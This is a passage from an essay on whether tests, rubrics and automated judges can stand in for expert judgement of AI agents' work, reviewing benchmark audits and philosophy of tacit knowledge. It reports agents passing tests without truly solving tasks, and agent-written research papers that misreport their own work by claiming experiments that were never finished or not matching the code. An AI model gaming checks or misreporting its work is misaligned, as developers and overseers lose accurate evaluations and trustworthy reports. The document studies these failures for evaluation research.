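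Some published reliability figures are also too high. To save time, many projects use earlier judgements to choose pairs that seem close in quality. Tom Bramley, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, showed by simulation in 2015 that this inflates the usual measure of reliability and can produce a high figure even when the verdicts are random.

Comparative judgement also makes it harder to tell whether judges are responding to the right things. If they all prefer longer essays, the scale will be very reliable but will measure length. With a rubric, a candidate can see where she lost marks and complain. A department could ask its judges to write a sentence explaining each choice, but this would take time, and experts' explanations can't always be trusted.

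The method has one worthwhile use even for a department that keeps its rubric. The statistics that produce the scale also identify essays whose wins and losses don't fit it, such as one that beats several of the best essays but loses to mediocre ones. B could easily be one of them. The department could then ask its examiners to reread B and argue about it, without having to argue about the other 99.

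## Can tests and rubrics replace experts in judging the work of artificial agents?

An artificial agent is an AI system that carries out tasks of several steps and delivers a result, such as a working program or a research paper. Examiners in a department with 100 essays have time to argue about one of them, but an agent's developers rarely do, because they may need to judge thousands of results in a week. They also use the scores to train the agent to produce more of whatever scored well, so it can learn bad habits if the scoring is flawed.

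Suppose the department asks an agent for a program that adds up the marks on its rubric. The easiest way to judge the program is an executable test, which runs it on Essay A's marks and checks that the answer is 16. A rubric for judging the program can cover more, such as whether it copes with a missing mark and whether the code is easy to read. A person or an automated judge (an AI model used to score results) can apply this rubric. Alternatively, the woman who looks after the department's software can read the program and say whether she would use it.

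A program that returned 16 for Essay A's marks and 15 for any others would pass tests on both essays. Programmers meet this form of Kripke's problem about plus and quus in practice, and they deal with it by adding tests. A few dozen varied tests would catch nearly any honest mistake. Tests help less if training has rewarded the agent for passing them, because the agent may have learned to find ways to pass without adding the marks.

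### Failing good work and passing bad work

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that people checked before its release. An agent reads a bug report from a real software project and changes the code, and the project's own tests are then run on the result. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that AI models often failed. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that at least 59.4 per cent of these had tests that reject correct solutions. A test might call a new function by a name that the task description doesn't mention. The rate for the whole set is presumably lower, because the auditors chose tasks on which models did badly, but the faulty tasks they found, about 82, make up about one in six of the 500.

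Tests also pass work that experts would not accept without changes. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave an agent 18 tasks from open-source projects. The agent passed the projects' tests 38 per cent of the time, but METR's reviewers thought none of its solutions could go into the project without more work. They found too little documentation, too few new tests and untidy code.

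That agent is now old. In March 2026 METR published a follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, in which four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes written by various agents. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. METR adjusted for the maintainers also rejecting some human-written changes that their projects had once accepted. The agents had no chance to revise their work after review, as a human programmer would, so the study doesn't show that they couldn't have produced acceptable changes.

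A test checks whether the software now behaves correctly in certain cases. The maintainers also wanted to know whether the next person to edit the code would understand it. A program can check part of this, such as formatting, but most of it would have to go into a rubric or be left to the maintainer's judgement.

When researchers already have a correct answer, they can compare a test of the result with a rubric for the work. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) has 16 tasks built from published biological studies that measured something in microscope images, for example by tracking cells over time. Each attempt received two scores. The outcome score was based on a comparison of the agent's files with the published result. For the process score, an AI model that can interpret images used an expert-written rubric to assess the agent's choice of method, quality control and documentation.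 Human experts checked the quality of these scores.

Without the published answer, the process score couldn't separate correct attempts from wrong ones. An agent can choose a sensible method, document every step and still lose track of the cells. Even if the automated judge applied the rubric as an expert would, the rubric didn't measure whether the result was right. It can't replace the published answer, but it may still be worth having, because an agent can also get the right answer by luck or by remembering the publication.

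### How much of a preference can be stated?

Most essays, stories and research papers have no published answer to check them against, so developers who want to score them cheaply have to turn people's preferences into criteria. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much gets lost. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including mathematics, programming, journalism, fiction and humour, along with about 317 million judgements that people had already made of them, such as a conference accepting a paper or readers voting for a joke. They used these to create 42 tasks, each requiring a prediction of which texts people had preferred.

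The researchers then compared three kinds of model.

1. The program model used only features that a program can check, such as a text's length or whether software still passes its tests.
2. The criteria model added features stated in words, which an automated judge scored. For stories, one was that the prose reads aloud without stumbles. For mathematical answers, one was that no step hides an assumption.
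3. The text model learned from the texts themselves and what had happened to them, and could use the criteria scores too where they helped.

The criteria model is roughly like the novices who read a page of instructions on chicken sexing. The text model is more like a trainee who sorts thousands of birds and is told after each one whether he was right.

The researchers compared the models by AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen story that readers favoured than to a randomly chosen story that they didn't. Tossing a coin gives 0.5, and a perfect model would reach 1.

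For stories that readers voted on at an internet forum, the AUC was 0.609 for the program model, 0.665 for the criteria model and 0.792 for the text model. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the criteria model scored 0.165 above chance and the text model 0.292. Dividing 0.165 by 0.292 gives an articulated share of about 57 per cent. The researchers call the remaining 43 per cent the articulability gap, meaning the part of the predictable preference that the criteria missed. By the same calculation, the program model accounts for only 37 per cent.

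The researchers searched hard for criteria, though they may still have missed the right ones. They used four automatic methods to propose criteria from examples, and drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in rubrics, professional guidance and forum rules. As the list for stories grew from 8 criteria to 144, AUC rose only from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at about 0.668.

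They also estimated the value of the criteria they hadn't found, using ecologists' method for estimating how many species they have yet to see. Suppose the last round of proposals raised AUC by 0.01, and 30 per cent of the proposals were new. The remaining criteria should then add no more than about 0.01 × 0.3/0.7, or 0.004. This assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria first. The estimate is also for the whole pile of essays, not for each essay. A criterion such as "shows that the question is confused" would hardly change the AUC if one essay in 200 did this, but it would change the result for Essay B.

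No expert wrote a rubric for this study, and an automated judge did all the scoring. So the gap is between a model that learned from examples and another that used a large collection of criteria, mostly gathered or invented by machine. A good editor might write better criteria, or apply the same ones better.

### Is the rest quality?

The text model may also have relied on features unrelated to quality. For example, if a forum's readers mostly vote in the evening, and the evening's stories tend to be about ghosts, a model can do well by detecting ghost stories. Spangher and colleagues therefore listed features they considered spurious, estimated how much of the text model's score those features could predict, and subtracted it.

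Stories had 70 such features, and removing them lowered the text model's AUC from 0.792 to 0.737. This raises the articulated share from 57 per cent to about 70 per cent, because 0.165 is now divided by 0.237. The table shows the same correction for some other tasks.

| What people preferred | Program model | Criteria model | Text model | Text model without spurious features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
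| Stories with many votes | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 0.737 |
| Research papers with many citations | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 0.773 |
| Jokes with many votes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 0.641 |
| Public comments that an agency answered | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 0.733 |
| Mathematical answers the asker accepted | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 0.579 |

After correction for length, the text model does worse than the criteria model on jokes, comments and mathematical answers, so no gap remains. The researchers made this correction for 13 tasks, and the text model stayed ahead in only three. They argue that the correction is too severe. A long story may be better partly because it is long, so subtracting everything associated with length also removes some real quality. They regard the other ten results as uninformative, not as evidence against a gap.

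That is a fair reply, but it leaves their general claim, that there are robust gaps in every field, weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The evidence is good for stories and citations, where a gap remains even after a correction that was probably too strong. For most other tasks, nobody yet knows whether the text model learned something about quality that the criteria missed or learned a shortcut.

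Deciding which features are spurious is also hard. The features removed from stories included the number of punctuation marks in dialogue and the number of short paragraphs, but a critic might say that lively dialogue is part of what makes a story good. The researchers used several statistical checks, then had an AI model make the final decision about whether each feature concerned the quality of the work or merely its circumstances. Their measure of how much of a standard can be put into words therefore depends on a prior judgement about what belongs to the standard. They acknowledge that this last step "is not a test and cannot be replaced by one".

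They don't claim to have measured tacit knowledge. A gap means that a trained model predicted people's choices better than a list of criteria did, but those people didn't necessarily know something they couldn't put into words. Nor does a small gap mean that a standard is codifiable, since some stated criteria, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when read aloud, are ones a clerk couldn't apply. For example, before the correction, stated criteria accounted for about 85 per cent of what the text model could predict about votes for jokes, but across the humour tasks programs could check only about a third of what the criteria captured.

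Two people also read 50 texts per task that the text model rated much higher than the criteria model did, and tried to say what the texts had in common. They often noticed clear writing, a twist, or a new idea. These are ordinary terms, but they were hard to apply because, unlike an examiner who has read 300 essays on the ship, an automated judge that reads one text at a time has no easy way to tell whether an idea is new.

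### Experts were easier to state than crowds

Spangher and colleagues found expert judgement easier to put into words than popular taste. Stated criteria accounted for the largest share of the predictable preference when experts had picked the best texts from a pool, and for the smallest share when a crowd had voted. For academic papers, the share was 64 per cent for papers that a conference singled out, 61 per cent for acceptance and 58 per cent for citations. These figures are close together, and the first is unsettled because a longer search for criteria might have raised it. The contrast is clearer in fiction, where the criteria model did at least as well as the text model on one editorial list of the year's best short pieces.

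One possible explanation is that editors and juries have to defend their choices, so they prefer texts they can give reasons for. Another is that large groups develop norms that none of their members could write down, as Collins says of collective tacit knowledge. The gap tended to be wider where more people took part in each decision, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks, which supports the second explanation. Votes and citations also reflect how many people happened to see something, which no criterion of quality would capture.

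But none of the models predicted the experts' selections well. For the list of short fiction, the criteria model's AUC was 0.605 and the text model's was 0.593, so both missed nearly everything that decided the editors' choices. The articulated share compares these two models, so it leaves out anything that neither can predict. The editors may have been inconsistent, like the wine judges who gave the same bottle different medals, or they may have been responding to qualities that no model of this size can learn from a few hundred examples. The study shows that the predictable part of expert preference was easier to state, but this doesn't mean that most of what experts know can be stated.

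### Choosing by the criteria

An agent trained on a rubric will produce whatever scores well on it. If the rubric leaves something out, the agent isn't rewarded for including it and may sacrifice it for something the rubric does reward. Spangher and colleagues studied what happens when a model uses criteria to choose one winner from a group of texts, a choice people had already made.

When the criteria model and the text model chose different winners, the text model's choice matched people's more often, by 1.5 to 1 for stories and 4.4 to 1 for citations. The text model did better in 13 of the 16 tasks where the researchers could make this comparison. They also weakened the criteria model by giving it fewer criteria, and its choices got worse as the gap grew.

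Three AI models then wrote stories and answers to the same prompts that people had responded to, and the criteria model and the text model ranked each pool of texts. On average, the text model's top-ranked text came at about the 70th percentile of the criteria model's ranking, and the criteria model's top-ranked text came at about the 60th percentile of the text model's. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria model gave a higher rank to a scene between a master and his apprentice that was half dialogue. The scene had top marks for escalation and payoff and none for voice. The text model gave a higher rank to a first-person account with no dialogue, which had top marks for voice and none for escalation or payoff.

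We would expect this if choosing by stated criteria misses whatever they leave out, while choosing by overall appeal keeps most of what they include. But nobody asked readers which of the generated stories were better, so both models may have chosen badly. The researchers also didn't train an agent on the criteria. According to the paper's summary, articulating a preference shifts it away from its tacit part, which is a reasonable prediction but still needs to be tested.

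### Research papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest comparison between rubrics and experts' verdicts on agents' own work. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and set the conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet. As far as they knew, nobody had published such a follow-up, so there was no existing answer to compare the agents' work with. An AI agent turned the proposals and conditions into instructions and rubrics, which the scientists corrected line by line, making 112 edits. The instructions included every condition, so the agents being tested had them in advance.

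Nine agents tried all 15 problems. An automated judge then used each paper, its code and its records to check whether the work was honest, complete and good enough for the scientist who had proposed it. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the honesty check. The paper didn't match the code in 90 submissions, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never finished. An expert who read only the papers could easily have missed these problems, since a false report can read just like a true one.

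To test whether the rubrics agreed with experts, the researchers gave each original author three of the papers without saying which agent wrote them. The authors judged whether each paper had achieved what they asked for, listed its main weaknesses as a reviewer would, and compared its quality and impact with their own paper's. The researchers then split the answers into separate criticisms and checked whether the rubric covered each one and, if so, whether the automated judge had reached the same view.

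| What the expert was asked about | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Covered, with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving the aim | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Main weaknesses | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Quality and impact | 73 | 55 | 35 |

Agreement was complete on achieving the aim. It was about 69 per cent on quality and impact when averaged by paper, or 64 per cent when all the criticisms are pooled. Both percentages exclude criticisms the rubric didn't cover. If we include them, the rubric and the automated judge together reproduced only 35 of the 73 criticisms, or 48 per cent.

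The perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The people who judged whether the papers achieved the aim had also set the conditions, so they were unlikely to disagree much with their own list. The study also started from faults that the experts had found, so it can show that the rubric catches those faults, but not how often it would penalise something that an expert considers fine, as the department's rubric did with B. No submission met all the conditions, so nobody knows whether a successful submission would pass the rubric.

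Two of the disagreements about quality show different ways a rubric can fall short. One scientist complained that the papers told no story and didn't guide readers through the results, which no rubric item covered. Another complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it had led to the new method. The rubric did have items on whether the literature supported the choice of method and how seriously the paper engaged with that literature. The automated judge was confident that the paper did well on both, and cited a long list of methods that the paper had compared. The scientist didn't dispute that the comparisons were there, but denied that they explained anything.

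The department could fix the first kind of failure by adding an item, but not the second, because the criterion was already there and the judge applied it badly. Ryle's chess player had likewise memorised every tactical maxim but applied them badly.

In July 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues asked experts for an overall verdict instead, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors assess the results. The agents completed all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Two papers is a very small sample, and authors who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. Still, the outcome resembles METR's in that the agents could do the parts of the job that are easiest to check, but people who knew the field didn't accept the work.

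### Does it matter who writes the rubric?

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that developers need experts to write good rubrics and can't leave the task to an AI model alone. Most of the researchers work at Forum AI, a company that builds automated judges from expert advice, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

Researchers studied how AI models report the news. Experts assessed the models' answers, explained their assessments and helped write standards for rating the sources cited. Two other experts applied these standards separately, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The researchers adjusted an automated judge until its ratings matched the experts' as closely as possible. They then asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to write their own rubrics for the same job.

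| | Judge built with experts | Codex alone | Claude Code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking sources as experts did | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Spotting the sources experts called bad | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Ranking whole answers by their sources | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

In each row, 1 means perfect agreement with the experts and 0 is about what chance would produce. The judge built with experts did much better in every row, but its ranking of whole answers was still only loosely related to the experts' ranking.

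The comparison was uneven. The researchers had tuned their judge on hundreds of sources that experts had already rated, whereas the coding agents had a short description of the task, no rated examples and one chance to revise. The researchers also counted a source as bad if it fell into certain categories, such as commercial content, that came from the experts' own standards, which the coding agents couldn't have known. So the result shows that an AI model doesn't guess a particular group's standards from a brief description. To show that the experts' reasons mattered, as opposed to their ratings, the researchers would need to give a coding agent the same rated examples without the reasons. They call the comparison preliminary and plan further tests of what the experts contribute.

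Their standards for political neutrality are closer to the problem with B. An answer that presents one side looks biased unless the user asked for the case for that side. If the question contains a false assumption, the answer should correct it. Treating a weak case as equal to a strong one is also a fault. The experts therefore settled on a flowchart in which the grader first identifies the kind of question and then applies the standards for that kind. The department's amended criterion, that an essay should cover both sides unless it shows the question to be confused, would fit into the flowchart quite easily.

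People could apply this criterion fairly consistently. Two experts working separately agreed well beyond chance about which answers were neutral, scoring 0.72 where 1 is perfect agreement, and the automated judge agreed with the experts in about 86 per cent of cases. These are good results for a criterion with so many exceptions. But when a larger group of experts still couldn't agree, the majority decided the final verdict, so the judge learned a single answer even where reasonable people disagreed.

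### The case for rubrics

Sadler was right that no preset list of criteria captures everything that matters in a piece of work, and the studies of agents support his view. But for an agent's developers, the alternative to a rubric is whatever expert time they can get, not an ideal judge.

Once somebody has written a rubric, an automated judge can apply it quickly. In Lee and colleagues' study, the judge took about 63 hours to assess 135 submissions, or 28 minutes each, including the code and records. A scientist could easily spend a day on one submission, and few would have time to do this for every new version of an agent.

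Rubrics can also make judging more consistent, though they don't guarantee it. Spangher and colleagues mention a study in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60 per cent of the time. Having the inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. Automated judges have a similar problem. Lee and colleagues had two of them each assess the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade every time for 86.5 per cent of the submissions, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7 per cent, although it was slightly steadier on the individual items.

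This can happen because a submission passes only if it passes every item. If a sound paper must pass 40 items and the judge wrongly fails it on each one 1 time in 100, the paper passes all 40 only 67 per cent of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent. Small error rates matter more when rubrics are long and strict, so the researchers took a majority vote over four runs. Their main judge was GPT-6 Astra, and the highest-scoring agent ran on the same model. AI models tend to rate writing from their own family more highly, which is why Spangher and colleagues didn't use models from their judge's family to generate texts. None of the papers that the scientists checked came from GPT-6 Astra, so they couldn't have noticed such a bias.

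The best reason to keep rubrics may be that people can challenge the scores. If an agent loses points for reporting an experiment it never ran, the developer can check the records and show that the agent did run it. If an expert objects that the paper tells no story, she has nothing to look up, but she can ask him what he means. A model like the one that learned from the stories themselves would be harder to challenge than either. It predicted readers' votes better than any list of criteria, but it gives only a number, which may partly reflect the paragraph breaks.

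It makes sense to use tests and rubrics to check the conditions that any acceptable result must meet, and to have experts judge only the work that meets them. At the moment this would save nearly all of the experts' time, since only one of the 135 submissions was both honest and complete. As agents improve, more of their work will meet these conditions and need an expert's judgement.

Developers who use a rubric this way risk rejecting an agent's equivalent of Essay B before anyone has read it. A paper should fail if it reports an invented experiment, whatever its other merits, but not because its structure is unconventional. The developers could let through honest submissions that narrowly miss some other condition. They could also have an expert read a few randomly chosen rejections to find out what good work the rubric is excluding.

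## Can an artificial agent judge whether a result is good?

An agent that could tell its good papers from its bad ones would save experts more time than a rubric does, because it could fix or discard the bad ones before anyone saw them. Several philosophers have argued that computers can't make that judgement. The best known is Hubert Dreyfus, who began by criticizing programs that worked very differently from today's agents.

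### Dreyfus and the written rules

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus ridiculed such predictions in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, and attacked the assumptions behind them in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Programs of that period applied explicit rules to symbols. Some researchers believed that people think this way too. Others assumed only that rules could represent everything people know, whether or not people think by following rules. Dreyfus rejected both views, arguing that people use rules against a background of unstated knowledge, which comes from their bodies, goals and culture and lets them recognize what matters in a situation.

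The philosopher John Haugeland illustrates the problem in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, his 2006 interview with Pagondiotis. A program has to translate "The box was in the pen". A person realises that a box won't fit inside a fountain pen, so the pen must be a playpen. Programmers can store the sizes of boxes and pens, but the program also has to find out that size matters here, and the number of combinations of facts it might have to search explodes. If the previous sentence was "They never found the microfilm", the box may be tiny and the pen a fountain pen. Ryle's chess player had the same problem with his maxims. Haugeland called the results of a generation's work on this problem dismal, though he knew of no proof that it was insoluble.

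Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, recalls that Dreyfus became notorious for predicting that no computer would beat a grandmaster. (Dreyfus protested that he had never said a computer couldn't play chess.) He thought that grandmasters see the board as a whole, while a program can only work through a tree of moves that soon grows too big. To nearly everyone's surprise, programs needed only to search a little further ahead and estimate the strength of positions to beat any human. So Dreyfus was wrong about what calculation could achieve in chess, but he may still have been right about how grandmasters play.

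Today's agents run on language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text from an enormous number of examples. Nobody gives them rules about playpens or essays. Dreyfus's objection to written rules doesn't apply to them, and their success lends some support to his view that written rules were the wrong place to start.

A language model still follows rules, because it runs on a computer that does only arithmetic. Suppose a model with six billion adjustable numbers ranked essays as well as the examiner. Clerks like de Prony's could in principle do its calculations by hand without knowing any philosophy. Each word would take roughly 12 billion multiplications and additions, so one clerk doing one every ten seconds would need nearly 4,000 years per word. Because the rules would exist, the standard for essays would be codifiable, at least in the literal sense, although nobody could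 learn anything about essays from the code.

The clerk wouldn't be judging the essays. John Searle argued similarly in 1980 that no program understands language, because he could follow English instructions for answering questions in Chinese without understanding any Chinese. Haugeland thought this was beside the point, because nobody had claimed that the part of the system that carries out the instructions would understand Chinese, only that the whole system might.

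### Rules that nobody wrote

If a model has learned a rule, it should be possible to find out which one. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Davies's definition concerns what goes on inside a system, while Polanyi was describing what people know but can't tell.

Davies describes three ways a system can be related to a rule. It may have the rule written down and look it up. It may merely conform to the rule, as when a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs fits "pointed ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat" equally well. Or it may have tacit knowledge of the rule, which requires a single internal mechanism to be responsible for all the cases the rule covers.

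Budding describes a hypothetical small network that completes sentences about landmarks. If it has memorised each sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately, it can answer "Paris" every time with no shared component. Another network might give the same answers because one component handles every sentence about the tower. Researchers can distinguish the two by altering parts of each. Altering the shared component in the second network should change all its answers about the tower together, whereas altering one memorised sentence in the first should leave the others unchanged.

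Davies denied that neural networks could meet his conditions. He thought all inputs with the same meaning had to share an identical feature that sets off the same process, but a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the features only need to be nearly identical. Language models represent words as long lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists, which can set off the same process.

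Budding's evidence comes from experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They changed a small part of an early language model, GPT-J, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave the new answer to differently worded questions, while most of its unrelated answers stayed the same. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to spread or affected other answers, and a later study found that edits at other places in the network worked about as well, so the method may not find where a model stores a fact.

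An essay-marking model might have tacit knowledge of this kind. Suppose researchers found that altering one component changed the model's verdict on every essay that shows a question to be confused, and on no others. That would be good evidence that the model was doing more than conforming to the department's amended criterion. But Davies's test can only show which rule guides a system, and the rule may be a bad one. The same experiment could show that a model has tacit knowledge of a rule that longer essays are better. Budding mentions an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark that happened to be on all the horse pictures.

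### Answering to the world

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith thinks that current systems manipulate representations that mean something to us, but don't understand what those representations are about. He calls this *reckoning* and distinguishes it from *judgement*, which requires knowing the difference between appearance and reality, and revising one's representation of the world when it doesn't fit.

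drossbucket's *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) quotes his example of a computer told to copy a file to the USB stick in its slot. Just before it does so, a trickster swaps the stick. The computer copies the file to the wrong one, and Smith's complaint is that it has no means of distinguishing "the stick in the slot" from the particular stick its user meant.

A computer could check the stick's serial number, but Smith could answer that "the stick with this number" is just another description, which a forged stick might fit. But forgeries can fool people too. If someone swapped B for a perfect copy with one sentence changed, the examiner would mark the copy. Smith's argument depends on the examiner seeing, once told, that she had marked the wrong essay and that this mattered. It is hard to say what a machine would have to do to show the same understanding. drossbucket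 finds it unclear throughout the book whether Smith is sketching a definite mechanism or leaving room for a future theory.

Smith takes part of the answer from Haugeland, who thought that computers don't "give a damn". Schrier, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, explains this as a lack of stakes. An animal that misreads its surroundings may die, while nothing happens to a program that labels a cat as a dog. This seems too demanding as an account of judging essays, because nothing much happens to the examiner either if she undermarks B. Smith could say that she has a general commitment to getting things right, which she brings to her marking. He thinks that no existing or planned approach would give a machine this commitment, but he doesn't rule out that a machine could have it.

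Haugeland was less open to the possibility. He pointed out that the moon "follows" the rule of its orbit, and that a computer is more interesting because it will carry out whatever rule someone gives it. But people can also refuse. He thought that distinguishing what one is told to do from what one ought to do is not a matter of obeying a higher-priority rule, and he was "quite confident" that computational machines cannot do it. In the interview, he called the idea that a conscientious refusal is just obedience to another rule "absurd, and even vile", but he gave little argument for his view.

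His account of what caring involves is more useful. A scientist with *ordinary* responsibility minds when theory and observation disagree, and works to find out why. She usually succeeds, but if she keeps failing, she may need a deeper responsibility, the readiness to give up the whole framework. The examiner shows ordinary responsibility when she notices that B's total doesn't match her opinion and rereads the essay. She would show the deeper kind if she came to doubt the department's whole idea of what an essay is for.

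*Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies Haugeland's ideas to language models. It argues that care and responsibility make understanding possible, so they can't be extras that engineers add to a system that already understands. On this view, a model without them can't be close to understanding.

### Growing up among people

Harry Collins agrees that something is missing, but he looks for it in how people grow up. He asked an early version of ChatGPT who he was, and it credited him with six books. One seemed not to exist, and two had altered titles of other people's books. But he means his explanation to apply to any system that learns mainly from text on the internet.

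Collins speculates that a small child gets her first idea of truth from a family that calls the same thing by the same name every time. Research scientists likewise work in small groups whose members trust one another and agree on what to ignore. A language model, by contrast, starts by learning from science, advertising and conspiracy theories together, and its developers pay people to correct its answers only afterwards. It writes well because nearly everybody whose text it learned from writes fluently, but those people don't agree about the facts.

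Collins argues that consciousness wouldn't help. He imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and has the whole internet but no family to guide her. She would be conscious but would form no stable picture of the world. He allows that machines that can recognise objects and follow speech might one day get the equivalent of a childhood.

*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) compares how language models gather data with how people build knowledge. It draws on a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained why they ignored a fringe paper. Deciding that a paper isn't worth reading is a judgement about results, and physicists seldom write it down.

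### Loose talk

All this may rely too heavily on the word "know". Löwenstein says it is fine to say that machines know how to do things, since loose talk does no harm, but that this doesn't settle whether they have genuine know-how. He thinks a pocket calculator lacks it, even one that double-checks its sums, because it doesn't learn from the checks in the relevant way or understand what it is doing. He is undecided about a robot that changes its behaviour in response to experience. In his view, it has know-how if and only if what it takes from experience amounts to conceptual understanding and knowledge.

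Löwenstein's discussion of a human patient suggests how he might treat a language model. After a surgeon removed part of his brain in 1953, a man known as H.M. could form almost no lasting memories of facts or events. He still got better with practice at tasks such as drawing while watching his hand in a mirror, though he never remembered practising. Löwenstein thinks that H.M. gained real know-how each time researchers explained the task, then lost it afterwards and kept only an ability from one session to the next.

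An agent may be in a similar position. If the examiner explains why B's omission is justified, the agent may mark the next ten scripts accordingly, then forget the explanation when a new conversation begins unless it kept notes or somebody retrained it. By Löwenstein's reasoning, forgetting the explanation wouldn't show that the agent had failed to understand it at the time.

### Four conditions

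Each account of know-how implies something about what a judge can do, and a department could check whether an agent can do it.

1. The agent gives different verdicts to good and bad results in cases it hasn't met before. Anyone who thinks know-how is a reliable ability will ask for this, and so will Sosa.
2. It finds and corrects its own mistakes. Ryle and Löwenstein require this, and it is most of what Haugeland means by ordinary responsibility.
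3. It rejects work that meets the stated criteria but is bad. A judge who answers to the world, and not just to the rubric, should manage this.
4. It revises a criterion for a reason. This is a small-scale version of Haugeland's deeper responsibility, and it is what the examiner wants to do about B.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could tell which of two competing ideas from published AI research had done better on a set of benchmarks, a firmer measure than votes or citations. They trained a model on 6,000 pairs of ideas, gave it a way to look up earlier papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs that had appeared after the underlying model's training data ended. It was right about 77 per cent of them, while leading models without the special training did no better than guessing.

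The researchers also recruited 25 experts. On ideas about language processing, the system was right 64.4 per cent of the time and the experts 48.9 per cent, no better than chance. Kahneman and Klein would probably expect a formula to beat experts in this field, because the cues are weak and researchers see the outcomes of few ideas besides their own. The test is also only of predicting benchmark results, and a good idea can do worse on a benchmark than a weaker one. Even so, the system meets the first condition for this task. It did less well on unpublished ideas, at 63.6 per cent, which may be closer to what a developer could expect in use.

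*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 models by planting the same mistakes in either a user's message or the model's own half-finished answer. The models were much better at correcting mistakes in the user's message than in their own answers. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89.3 per cent.

The models evidently could correct these mistakes but seldom did so in work that appeared to be their own. They resemble Löwenstein's man who didn't recognise himself on a monitor, except that the models hadn't made the mistakes. He suggests that the cause is the training examples, which mostly show finished answers and rarely show anyone noticing an error halfway through. Models rewarded for reaching the right answer learn to correct themselves, so newer ones trained this way should do better.

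Yet the problem persists in longer work. In Lee and colleagues' study, the same model ran both the main judge and the highest-scoring agent, and as judge it found faults in papers it had submitted as author. The agent may have overlooked the faults, run out of time, or learned in training that work that looks finished gets rewarded. Which explanation is right matters to the second condition, because only overlooking the faults would be a failure of judgement.

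*More problems of large language models* (2026) lists 13 kinds of failure, three of which it classes as failures of reflexivity. It gives an example of each kind, which shows that such failures happen but not how often.

The automated judge in Lee and colleagues' study failed to detect that a paper's comparisons only met the criteria. It gave the paper credit for them, although the scientist said they explained nothing.

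Fringe science is a harder test, since a fringe paper can have equations, references and a confident tone. For *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), researchers based a model on ten fringe papers about gravitational waves and asked it and ChatGPT 5.1 the same six questions. Both answered yes when asked whether anyone had detected gravitational waves, but the fringe model added that the signals weren't what Einstein's theory describes. Experts gave its full answer 2 and 1 out of ten, and ChatGPT's 7 and 6. The non-physicists on the team admit that they couldn't have told the difference without help.

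Collins's explanation fits the fringe model well, although a student who had read only those ten papers would presumably have done no better. It fits ChatGPT less well, because ChatGPT gave a mostly orthodox answer even though there is plenty of fringe physics on the internet. Perhaps its developers' corrections were enough of an upbringing for a question that every textbook answers. A fairer test of judgement would use new papers, some sound and some fringe, that nobody had yet discussed in print. The model would also have to accept the sound ones, because rejecting every paper would meet the third condition too easily.

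**Revising a criterion.** Automatic methods can propose criteria, as they did in Spangher and colleagues' study, but there they only looked for features that fitted verdicts people had already given. The examiner has no such verdicts. She thinks a criterion fails to serve its purpose, and she has to say what that purpose is.

A department could test this by giving an agent the original rubric, an explanation of its purpose, and a set of scripts that included B. The agent would pass if it objected to the last criterion, proposed a better one, and applied that to the other scripts, including any it had already praised. The department should also send it a bad objection, perhaps from a candidate who wants credit for 300 words on planks. If the agent accepted this objection too, it would be revising its criteria just because somebody had complained, which takes no expertise. Amended rubrics of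 this kind may be in the agent's training data, so the test would need a subject in which nobody had published the amendment.

### What such tests could settle

Some of the disagreement would end if an agent passed all four tests across several fields. Dreyfus's doubts about what computers could achieve would prove wrong in those fields, as they did in chess. Collins would have to accept either that judging doesn't need a human upbringing or that training had supplied a substitute. If agents kept failing on new fringe papers while improving at everything else, that would be good evidence for Collins's view.

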